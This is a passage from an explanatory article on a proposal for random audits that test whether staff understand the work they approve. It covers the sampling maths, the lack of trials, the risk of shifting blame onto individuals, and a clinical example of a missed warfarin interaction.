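Auditors would check only a random sample of the work. If a share f of all the work would fail, the chance that n audits find at least one failure is 1 − (1 − f)^n. For a 99% chance, auditors would need 17 audits if the failure rate is 25%, and 90 if it is 5%. The method is therefore better at revealing a widespread loss of understanding than at finding a single team that has stopped reading its code.

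Nobody has tried these audits in practice, according to the paper. The best evidence for them is earlier research in which people checked more carefully when they felt accountable, but that research didn't involve audits of this kind. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to give independent evaluators access similar to that of employees, which would make a trial easier, but neither has promised to test its staff's understanding.

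The audits could also shift blame onto individuals, as Htin fears human oversight does. To prevent this, the proposal makes understanding a collective responsibility and bars companies from punishing staff for a poor result. Staff might still feel pressure if their failure delays an important release.

Someone can also understand a piece of work and still miss an error in it, so an audit doesn't measure how well people catch errors. But the audit's open questions might expose some omissions that a quick approval wouldn't. If an auditor asked the doctor why her reply was safe for this patient, she might remember the warfarin. The audit would protect that patient only if it happened before the clinic sent the reply.
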